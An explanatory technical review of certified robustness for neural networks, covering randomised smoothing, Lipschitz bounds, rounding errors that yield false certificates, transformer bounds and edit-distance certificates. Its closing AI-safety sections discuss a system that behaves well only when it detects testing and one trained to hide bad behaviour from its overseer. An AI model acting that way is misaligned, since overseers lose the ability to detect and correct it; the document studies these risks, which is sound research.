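With too little noise, the sampling cap limits the radius, and with too much, the vote becomes close and eventually goes to the wrong class.

The same trade-off appears with photographs. On ImageNet, the best σ that Cohen and colleagues tried for a radius of 0.5 was 0.25, which gave 67% accuracy and 49% certified accuracy. For a radius of 3, the best σ was 1, which gave 44% accuracy and 12% certified accuracy.

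The network also has to recognise noisy images, so developers usually add noise of the same σ to the training images. Salman and colleagues also train on attacks against the smoothed classifier. Training on larger attacks raised certified accuracy at large radii and lowered it at small ones.

### Certified accuracy and cost

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports the following results for σ = 0.5. The early-stopping method uses confidence limits that remain valid at every sample count, so it can stop before drawing all 100,000 copies.

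| Images | Method | Accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Trained without noise | 8.4% | 4.8% | 0.8% | 0% | 9.8 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Trained with noise | 63.4% | 51.8% | 41.4% | 21.8% | 9.8 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Trained with noise, early stopping | 63.6% | 51.2% | 40.9% | 22.0% | 1.2 s |
| ImageNet | Trained without noise | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 123.5 s |
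| ImageNet | Trained with noise | 56.5% | 52.7% | 45.4% | 34.6% | 123.5 s |
| ImageNet | Trained with noise, early stopping | 56.4% | 53.0% | 45.6% | 34.2% | 24.9 s |

Early stopping eliminates most of the running time with almost no loss. On a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, full sampling of a compact CIFAR-10 network took 691 seconds per image.

Lin and colleagues' own method is faster, but it approximates the network by a linear function around the input and samples from a distribution fitted to that approximation, rather than sampling the smoothed classifier itself. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, it gives 85.4% accuracy, compared with 8.4% from direct sampling. Its radii therefore describe the approximation and are not sound certificates for the smoothed classifier.

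On ImageNet, smoothing certifies more images than networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds. At a radius of 1, smoothing certifies 34.6% (see the table), compared with 22.4% for the largest LipNeXt. At a radius of 0.14, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports 56.1% for smoothing, compared with LipNeXt's 41.2%. Smoothing needed 2,000 runs of the network per image for that result, whereas LipNeXt needs one run and no sampling for its margin certificate.

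Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the computation by weakening the guarantee. They tune a test on a set of unlabelled images so that, on average over future inputs, it approves at most 5% whose answer a perturbation has changed. The test needs one run of the network, plus 50 to choose the class. It approves 56% of images, compared with 70% for full smoothing. Both shares include wrongly classified images. Because the 5% limit is an average, the rate may be much higher for a particular kind of image.

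Another approach uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, to clean the noisy copies before classifying them. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* that one such method took 52 minutes to certify a single ImageNet image with 10,000 copies. They train one network to clean and classify in a single pass, and report 5.3% higher certified accuracy on average than an earlier diffusion-based method, with about 1/85 of the computation. On handwritten digits, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reaches 92.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.25 by training the classifier on the denoiser's likely mistakes.

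### Norms other than the Euclidean

A Euclidean certificate also covers every perturbation whose sum norm is below R, because the sum norm is never smaller than the Euclidean norm. Noise drawn uniformly from an interval works well for sum-norm certificates. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, networks trained with such noise certified 43.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 37.7% of ImageNet images at a sum-norm radius of 2.

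Certifying changes in the maximum norm is much harder. A change of r in each of d pixel values has Euclidean length r√d, so a Euclidean radius R certifies only R/√d per value. For R = 0.5, that is 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values, and 0.33/255 on ImageNet, whose images have 150,528. At R = 0.5, the noise-trained network in the table is certified on 41.4% of CIFAR-10 images, while the best box certificates reached 66.0% at 2/255.

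Covering every change of up to 8/255 per pixel on ImageNet would require a Euclidean radius of 12.2. With 100,000 noisy copies, the largest radius that can be certified is 3.8σ, so the noise's standard deviation σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white.

Changing the noise distribution does not remove the obstacle. Let ε be noise with a root-mean-square size of σ on each of an image's d pixel values, and let s be a pattern of plus and minus signs, one for each value. The mean of (s·ε)² over the noise and all sign patterns is dσ², so at least one pattern has a mean of at most dσ² over the noise. For that pattern, adding rs to the image has the same effect as shifting s·ε by rd. If σ is below r√d/4, Chebyshev's inequality shows that a classifier with its threshold halfway along this shift gives the first answer on at least 75% of noisy copies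 before the change and at most 25% after it. A 75% vote therefore cannot guarantee, for every network, that the majority answer survives changes of up to r per value unless σ is at least r√d/4, which is about 3 for r = 8/255 on ImageNet. Lin and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Blum and colleagues on the same problem, *Random smoothing might be unable to certify ℓ∞ robustness for high-dimensional images*.

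How much this matters depends on how much noise the images tolerate. Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images tolerate more, because a network can average neighbouring pixels. Averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels divides the noise by four, so σ = 3.2 on a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 0.8 on one of 56 by 56. To certify 8/255, the network would still have to assign the same class to almost all noisy copies of that smaller picture.

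## When is a certificate wrong on a real computer?

The proofs in the earlier sections concern real numbers, but a computer can store only some of them and rounds the rest. Single precision, a common format for running neural networks, keeps 24 significant binary digits, so just above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 it can represent only even whole numbers, and 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. Adding 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ from left to right therefore gives 0, while adding the two large numbers first gives 1. Double precision keeps 53 digits and gives 1 in either order. A network computes many long sums, and the order of the additions depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once.

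Rounding can also invalidate a Lipschitz constant derived in real arithmetic. In real arithmetic, (x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. In single precision, x = 1 gives 0, and the next number the format can store, about 1.0000001, gives 2, so the output changes about 17 million times as much as the input. Murray (2026) notes in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding can move a network's output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The program that computes the certificate also rounds, which can introduce errors into the certificate itself.

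### Estimating a norm from below

The certified radius margin/(√2·L) is safe only if L is at least the network's true Lipschitz constant. Power iteration, which Gouk and colleagues use to compute spectral norms, approaches the norm from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the radius too large.

*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) introduced Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above. It starts with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never below the spectral norm. Each step replaces the matrix A by AᵀA, which squares every singular value, so the largest one increasingly dominates the sum. After t steps, the 2ᵗ-th root of the Frobenius norm is an upper bound on the original spectral norm. With n singular values, the bound exceeds that norm by a factor of at most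 n^(1/2ᵗ⁺¹). For n = 512 and 12 steps, the excess is less than 0.1%.

A classifier with the scores 2x₁ and x₂ has a matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) and spectral norm 2. The table gives both estimates when power iteration starts from (0.1, 1), and the radius each implies for an input with margin 1.

| Steps | Norm, power iteration | Radius | Norm, Gram iteration | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
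| 0 | 1.01 | 0.697 | 2.24 | 0.316 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 0.595 | 2.03 | 0.348 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 0.398 | 2.001 | 0.353 |
| 3 | 1.98 | 0.357 | 2.000 | 0.354 |

The difference between the scores changes by at most √5 per unit of distance, so the answer first changes at distance 1/√5 ≈ 0.447. After one step, power iteration gives a certified radius of 0.595, so the certificate is false. After two steps, the radius is still larger than the proof justifies, but it happens to be safe. If power iteration started from (0, 1), the estimate would stay at 1 forever.

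Gram iteration can overflow. Twelve steps turn a singular value of 2 into 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, but double precision can only hold numbers up to about 2¹⁰²⁴. Programs therefore rescale the matrix at each step, and must undo the rescaling at the end so that the result is still an upper bound. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) proves that the method also works with other matrix norms in place of the Frobenius norm.

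### Faults in a certifier's code

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined a published program by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson that uses layers' spectral norms to certify classifiers. They found three faults besides its reliance on power iteration. The program added a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which made the estimated norm too low when weights were small. When weights were extremely small, rounding reduced the Lipschitz bound to 0, so the program certified everything. It also certified, at every radius, any input whose output scores were all equal, although such an input lies on the boundary between classes.

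To show the effect of the first fault, Tobler and colleagues prepared a handwritten-digit classifier with no special robustness. The program reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and certified at a radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

They then wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs that code meets its specification. The certifier uses Gram iteration and calculates with exact fractions. Between steps it shortens the numbers to 16 decimal places and adds the resulting error to the bound. Verification loosened the bounds very little. On a digit classifier trained for robustness, the verified program certified 95.74% of test images at a radius of 0.3, and the unverified program certified 95.76%. Attacks showed that at most 97.46% of the images were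 robust at that radius.

Computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for the digit network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, but this only has to be done once per network. Checking an output afterwards took about 8 milliseconds. The proof takes a few standard facts about matrices as axioms, covers only networks without biases, and assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic.

That last assumption is false in practice, and Murray, one of the certifier's developers, searched for certificates that are wrong as a result. For single-precision networks, the search found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the standard radii, a search among images with ordinary pixel values found none. Rounding errors in these networks are tiny, and most images pass the check by a comfortable margin.

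Murray then altered the networks to increase their rounding errors about a millionfold without changing their Lipschitz bounds. The altered digit classifier kept an accuracy of 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 test images at a radius of 0.3. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For an altered CIFAR-10 network, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9% of those issued, were false.

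### Networks that pass verification and fail in use

Complete verifiers, which settle every case given enough time, are more vulnerable to rounding error because their bounds leave no margin for it. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested the complete verifier MIPVerify on 64 images, with five ways of computing the network's convolutions. In 82 of the 320 combinations, they found an image within the permitted distance that the running network classified differently, although MIPVerify had ruled out any such image. The fastest convolution method, which also rounds least accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82.

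Jia and Rinard had adjusted the images to lie almost exactly at the limit of what MIPVerify would accept, so these figures don't mean that a quarter of ordinary certificates are false. CROWN, whose linear bounds are looser, certified none of the adjusted images, but it did give a false certificate for a network that Jia and Rinard had built to cause one.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built digit classifiers whose behaviour depends on how the computer runs them. One was 98.11% accurate in double precision and 0.11% accurate in single precision. Another was 98.11% accurate when it processed images in batches of ten and 0.11% accurate when it processed them one at a time, on the same graphics processor and with the same software.

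Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers on these networks, including β-CROWN (a component of α,β-CROWN), and tested some in several configurations. All of them detected the network that depended on batch size, but none detected the dependence on precision or the network whose bad behaviour appears only under rare orders of addition. Szász and colleagues never triggered this last behaviour in the eight environments they tried, but it is possible in principle. They also describe earlier work by Zombori and colleagues, who built a network that makes verifiers give wrong results because of rounding in their optimisation solver.

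Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such networks, but they matter when an inspector has to judge a network from a supplier who might gain by getting a false certificate.

The annual verification competition gives little idea of how often verifiers are wrong on ordinary networks. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong verdict, a rule that Ladner and colleagues report was still in force in 2026, and in 2025 it earned 10 for a correct one. However, the organisers generally don't know the right answer. Kaulen and colleagues explain that when tools disagree, the organisers check whether the one reporting a violation has a valid counterexample. A false proof therefore goes unnoticed unless another tool finds an input that refutes it. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists incorrect results and missing counterexamples under one heading,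 so an entry need not be a false proof. Outside the competition, Jia and Rinard cite two large tests in which the verifiers Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally gave incorrect results.

Even counterexamples depend on the software used to compute the network's outputs. In 2025, the outputs some tools reported differed from those of the organisers' program, and the organisers decided to rely on their own.

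### Remedies and their cost

A simple precaution is to leave a safety margin, for example by verifying a radius of 0.1 but claiming only 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing, because the rounding error depends on the network and can be far larger than the margin. Murray's altered networks are evidence of this.

Outward rounding is more rigorous because the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so its interval contains the result of exact arithmetic. But the interval may not contain the result the network computes when it runs. For the sum 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴, a verifier in double precision gets exactly 1, while a single-precision network gets 0. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are valid for the running network if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules as the network. If the order can vary, the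 verifier has to find the order that gives the most extreme result, which they suspect is NP-hard.

Murray avoids that search with a standard error bound that holds for every order. When a computer adds n numbers, the error is at most about (n − 1)·u times the sum of their sizes, where u is the largest relative error of one rounding, 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. For the three-term sum above, this allows an error of about 4, which is loose but covers both 0 and 1. Applying such bounds layer by layer limits how far rounding can move the difference between two scores. The certificate then requires

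margin > L·ε + E₁ + E₂,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of that difference in real arithmetic, E₁ limits the rounding error at the original input and E₂ limits it everywhere within distance ε. The check rejects every false certificate that Murray had found, and certifies nothing for the altered networks at the standard radii.

The table shows the share of test inputs that Murray certified for single-precision networks. For the last column, the program also ran each network in double precision and used the measured values to tighten the error bounds.

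| Data | Radius | Ignoring the network's rounding | Including it | Including it, with measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Clothing | 0.25 | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| Letters and digits, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| Particle physics | 0.1 | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

The CIFAR-10 network has the same architecture as the 62-class network, so its size doesn't explain why it loses so many certificates. The error bounds grow with the norm of the input vector, which is about 207 times the radius for CIFAR-10 and 35 times for the 62-class network. In double precision, including the rounding terms removes no certificates on any of the networks.

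Murray also replaced most of the exact fractions in Gram iteration with double-precision numbers and a proven error bound. This cut the computation for the CIFAR-10 network from many hours to about 20 seconds. A proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the theory but not the Python code that runs the certifier.

ERAN, an older verifier that accounts for rounding, loses far more. On four of five image networks, its single-precision mode certified at most 0.02% of test images with correct answers. Its double-precision mode certified 41% to 74%, but those certificates apply only to networks that run in double precision.

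Tobler and colleagues draw on the idea of verifying a small checker instead of the complicated program that finds the answer. LipSDP's multipliers suit this well. For the example network, the multipliers 5, 5/2 and 5/3 prove a Lipschitz bound of √5, and a checker can confirm this with exact fractions. If the solver rounds the last multiplier to 1.667, the condition narrowly fails for ρ = 5 but holds for ρ = 5.001. This raises the proven bound from 2.2361 to 2.2363, and nobody has to trust the solver. A branch-and-bound proof is much harder to check this way because it has to cover every case the search split the problem into.

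The developer can also remove the rounding problem from the network. If all weights and activations are multiples of fixed steps, the computer can do the sums in whole numbers, and the order of addition doesn't change the result as long as the numbers stay within range. Jia and Rinard recommend this approach, but note that researchers have studied robust training and verification much less for such networks.

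### Low-precision weights

Networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds need weights that meet the limit exactly, but rounding can prevent this. For example, the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) is a rotation and has norm 1. The 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits and stores these numbers as 0.6016 and 0.8008, which raises the norm to 1.0016. A hundred such layers stretch distances by a factor of 1.17, so a certified radius computed with L = 1 is 17% too large.

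Brau and colleagues raise this concern about LipNeXt, which uses reduced precision so that its weight updates take less compute. Its claimed Lipschitz constant of 1 therefore depends on the arithmetic used throughout training. A developer can correct for this after training by computing upper bounds on the norms of the stored weights in double precision and using the product of those bounds in place of 1.

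Running the network in low precision adds further errors that this correction doesn't cover. For a sum of 3,072 products, n·u is about 0.02% in single precision but 150% in half precision, a 16-bit format with 11 significant bits. Neither Murray's method nor ERAN certified anything in half precision. Some processors multiply in half precision but add in single precision, and Murray expects that analyzing this mixed arithmetic could make certificates possible on those processors.

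## How far do the bounds reach in transformers and language models?

The product bound doesn't apply directly to language models, which are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, represents each token as a vector and passes the vectors through many layers. Some are ordinary feed-forward layers. The others, called attention layers, replace each vector with a weighted average of all the vectors, with weights computed from the vectors themselves. An attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

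### Why attention has no finite constant

An attention layer gives every pair of tokens a score, usually the dot product of their vectors after each is multiplied by a learned matrix. Softmax turns each token's scores into the weights for its average over the tokens. If the tokens are single numbers and every learned parameter is 1, the score of x and y is xy, and the weight of y in the average for x is proportional to e^(xy).

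Take the three tokens x, t and −t. At x = 0 all scores are 0, so the weights are equal and the output for x is 0. As x rises, weight moves from −t to t. The slope of the output at x = 0 is

(1 + 2t²)/3,

which is 1 for t = 1, 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. With t = 10, raising x from 0 to 0.1 raises the output from 0 to about 5.8. No number limits the slope for every t. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove the same for vector tokens, and show that adding biases doesn't help.

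The function x² has the same problem, because x multiplies itself and the slope 2x grows without limit. The output of attention is much easier to bound. An average is never longer than the longest vector in it, so if no token is longer than R, no output is longer than R times the norm of V, the matrix that attention applies to the average.

### Bounds for tokens of limited size

Limiting the tokens to length R also makes the Lipschitz constant finite. For n tokens, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove the bound

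L ≤ √3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n),

where A combines the matrices that produce the scores. In the three-token example with R = 10, the bound is about 625, and the slope found above was 67. If R and both norms are 1, the bound is 39 for 100 tokens and 387 for 10,000.

Attention can actually produce the factor √n. If every token puts almost all its weight on the same token, moving that token by a distance d moves all n outputs by about d, which is a Euclidean change of about d√n. Castin and colleagues also give a bound that doesn't depend on n, but it grows exponentially with R². With both norms equal to 1, this bound is 30 for R = 1 and about 39,000 for R = 2. The first bound is 140 for R = 2 and 100 tokens.

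They then measured the local constant of single attention layers in two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, on texts of up to 100 tokens. The constant grew roughly as n^(1/4) on ordinary text and as √n on inputs built to be difficult. In the pretrained GPT-2 it sometimes grew faster than √n, apparently because longer texts also produced larger token vectors.

Standard transformers do limit R, because a normalisation layer rescales each vector before attention. But normalisation can be just as steep. For example, dividing a number by its own size sends 0.001 to 1 and −0.001 to −1, which widens the gap between them a thousandfold. Brau and colleagues note that the usual layer normalisation becomes arbitrarily steep as the entries of a vector approach one another. The problem therefore moves from the attention layer to the normalisation layer before it.

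### Replacing the steep parts

Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with the negative squared distance between the two transformed vectors. In the three-token example, a distant token then gets almost no weight, and the slope at x = 0 never exceeds about 1.65, whatever t is. The general proof requires both tokens of a pair to be transformed by the same matrix. The resulting bound depends on the number of tokens but not on their size. Going from 100 tokens to 10,000 slightly more than doubles the bound in the maximum norm and multiplies it by about 23 in the Euclidean norm.

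Another method keeps the dot product and rescales the scores. LipsFormer, a design for image transformers, instead scores tokens by the angle between them, replaces layer normalisation with a version that only centres the vector, and gives less weight to each layer's contribution.

The last change matters because a transformer layer adds its result to its input. If the result has Lipschitz constant 1, the sum can have constant 2, and 24 such layers together can reach about 17 million. A weighted average of input and result keeps the constant at 1. But LipsFormer doesn't limit the weight matrices during training, so the finished network's bound isn't known in advance.

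### A transformer trained under a bound

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limit the weights after every training step. Their optimiser, Muon, makes updates with a known maximum spectral norm, so they know how far one step can push a matrix over its limit. They then shrink the large singular values enough to compensate. They also remove the normalisation layers, average each layer's input with its output, and divide the attention scores by a larger number than usual.

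To compute the bound, the method first limits the size of the token vectors at each layer, then uses those limits to bound each attention layer, and finally combines the layers. It measures a token's size by the root mean square of its entries and a text's size by the size of its largest token.

A model with 2 million weights, trained on Shakespeare, had a bound below 2 and predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time. Its loss was lower than a published baseline's, though the baseline may not have been well tuned. The next table covers models with 145 million weights, trained on text from the web.

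| Model | Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Next token correct | Training tokens | Largest internal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | none | none | 39.4% | 0.7 billion | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 0.7 billion | 61 |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion | 14 |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion | 292 |
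| Newhouse and colleagues | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion | 160 |

Matching ordinary accuracy took four times as much text and left a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to certify anything useful. Newhouse and colleagues suspect that the bound is very loose, because the internal values stay small on real text. Those small values are evidence that the size limits inside the calculation are too high, but not that the network is insensitive to changes in its input, since a function can have small values and steep slopes. Training was stable with the limits, while the same architecture diverged without them.

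Even the bound of 10 guarantees little for text. Token vectors in that model have size at most 1, so two tokens can be 2 apart, and the bound allows the output scores to change by up to 20 when a user replaces one word.

*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) studies which functions these transformers can represent, and cites several vision transformers that use Lipschitz control for certified robustness. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilising training than to certification.

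### Counting edits instead of distances

Users change text by whole characters or words, so a number of edits is a more natural radius. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other.

Interval methods work poorly with this distance. They need inputs of fixed length, which excludes insertions and deletions. Replacements are also hard because, if any one character may change, the interval at every position has to include every character, so the resulting box contains every text of that length.

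*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) computes a Lipschitz constant per edit instead. The network represents a text as a sequence of vectors, so the paper uses a distance in which inserting or deleting a vector counts as that vector's length, and replacing one counts as the distance between the old and new vectors. One character edit moves the first sequence by a limited amount, and each convolutional layer multiplies that amount by at most a factor computed from its filters. If the margin is 5 and the constant is 2 per edit, no two edits can change the answer.

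The check takes one run of the network. On a set of news articles, 38.8% of the texts were both correctly classified and certified against one character edit, and 13.9% against two. The proof covers convolutional classifiers but not attention.

Randomised smoothing also works for transformers. Instead of adding noise, the program deletes each token with probability p and takes a vote over many shortened copies. If an attacker replaces r tokens, the program deletes all r of them with probability pʳ, and the remaining text is the same as for the original. The winning class's share of the vote therefore changes by at most 1 − pʳ. *CERT-ED* (2024) proves that replacements are the worst case, so this bound holds for any mixture of r edits.

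For a class with 95% of the vote, the certificate holds as long as pʳ is above 0.55. That allows no edits at p = 0.5, five at p = 0.9 and 59 at p = 0.99. But the classifier receives only about 20 tokens of a 200-token review at p = 0.9, and about two at p = 0.99. As with Gaussian noise, sampling makes the certificate valid only with high probability.

In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) vary the deletion rate with text length, because longer texts tolerate more deletion. They report that the typical number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because a 200-token text with a vocabulary of 30,000 already allows about 10³² ways to replace five tokens.

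An edit radius is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. A full paraphrase can be a hundred edits away, while adding "not" to "the film was good" takes one edit if tokens are words. A sentiment classifier certified against one edit on that sentence must give the same answer with and without "not", so the certificate proves that the classifier gets one of the two versions wrong.

### Worst-case guarantees in AI safety

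Some AI safety researchers want guarantees over all inputs because a very capable system might do irreversible damage the first time it fails badly. They only need the guarantee to rule out catastrophic behaviour, and accept that the system may still make ordinary mistakes.

Ordinary testing gives weak assurance here. If a system has behaved acceptably on n random inputs, and every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of at least one failure in the next m uses is m/(m + n + 1), or about 50% when there are as many uses as tests. This estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use, but a system that can tell the two apart could behave well only in tests.

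Proposals from around 2018 rely on adversarial training, verification and transparency tools, which let people understand a network's internal computations. The objection to adversarial training is that its search may miss failures that later occur in use. If finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, a year of searching is enough to find the 24th, and doubling the search time finds only one more. One answer is to make the search easier than the real task.

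Relaxed adversarial training does this by letting the adversary describe a situation without constructing it. For example, a system might misbehave only when its input contains the prime factors of a huge number that nobody has factored. An adversary can describe that input even though no tester can write it. In the proposal, an overseer built from the model itself with human help estimates how likely the situation is to arise in use and how likely the system is to behave unacceptably in it. Training penalises the product of these two probabilities.

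Critics object that this penalty could teach a system to hide bad behaviour from the overseer. The reply is that the overseer only has to work before the system has learned to deceive, so the danger is ordinary overfitting to an imperfect signal. This works only if the overseer catches the problem early. According to the proposal, the critical requirement is transparency, meaning that a good system has to be understandable enough for the overseer to become confident that it is safe.

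The argument for transparency is that training only shapes the parts of a network that are active on the training data. Competent harmful behaviour would have to use those parts, so an inspector could look for it on ordinary inputs. But nobody can guarantee that transparency tools reveal every failure in a form people understand, and training against the tools might remove only the failures they reveal.

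### Harmful behaviour is not a norm

Verification could in principle rule out every failure, but it needs an exact definition of failure. A bound on the output norm can't separate harmful text from harmless text, because a language model's next-token probabilities add up to 1 and so always have a Euclidean norm of at most 1. A bound on sensitivity can't separate them either, because a model that gives the same harmful answer to every question has a Lipschitz constant of zero.

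In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) disable parts of a small network and prove that one simple skill is gone, and another intact, for every input in a region. They use exact solvers for their simplest networks, and bound propagation over regions of token vectors for a small transformer with standard attention and normalisation.

Uddin and colleagues also prove that no finite set of deterministic tests can establish that a skill has been removed if the tester only observes outputs, because a narrow bump like those in the 3-SAT reduction can always fit between the test points. One of their networks passed all 40,401 tests on a grid, although the skill survived in a band 0.0006 wide, which a solver with access to the weights found. But the proofs need a rule that decides exactly whether an output shows the skill, and they warn that real harms may have no such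 rule.

One suggested way around this is to use a slow, trusted model of a human overseer as the specification. The verifier would prove that the fast system never produces an output that the slow model rejects. Critics reply that verification would have to evaluate the specification far more often than training does, which would take a great deal of computation. That might be tolerable if the requirement is easy to meet by a wide margin and most of the system's capacity goes into its actual task. Even then, any error in the model of the overseer would carry over into the guarantee.

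### Sound, complete and fast

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no polynomial-time procedure for certifying good behaviour over all inputs can be both sound and complete. A complete procedure certifies every system that meets the requirement.

Part of the argument is well founded. If P ≠ NP, the hardness of verification rules out a procedure with all three properties for ReLU networks in general. The result is stronger for programs with unlimited memory, because no algorithm can decide such questions for every program. Agarwal acknowledges that this stronger result doesn't apply to deployed language models, which have limited context and precision.

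A further theorem is meant to apply to fast verifiers even if P = NP, but its argument holds only for a tester who can run the system without reading its weights. Such a tester can try only finitely many inputs in a short time, and a bad system could behave well on all of them. Verifiers, however, read the weights. Agarwal's example is a function that outputs 1 when x exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. No finite set of queries is sure to settle whether θ is at most 0.05, but a verifier can look at θ directly because it is the function's only weight. If P were equal to NP, a program that reads the weights could verify ReLU networks exactly in polynomial time.

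The result that survives is about the hardest networks in a family, so fast, exact answers may still be possible for networks designed to be easy to verify. It also doesn't limit sound, fast methods to small regions, as Agarwal suggests it does, since the product bound holds over the whole input space.

What a procedure gains depends on which property it gives up:

- Without completeness, it can be sound and fast but must leave some good systems uncertified. Agarwal trained a network with 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 on a square. Interval bounds proved this on a smaller square covering 49% of the area, but not on squares covering 64% or more. The network was only 95% accurate on a grid, so the requirement may actually fail somewhere in the full square.
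- Without speed, it can settle every case, as branch and bound does for ReLU networks on a box.
- Without soundness, tests and benchmarks can assess a system of any size, but they may approve a bad one.

Agarwal places all current evaluations of language models' alignment in the last group and recommends that every safety claim state which property it gives up and which inputs it covers. For example, OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. That figure applies to the company's own test prompts and does not bound the model's behaviour on others.
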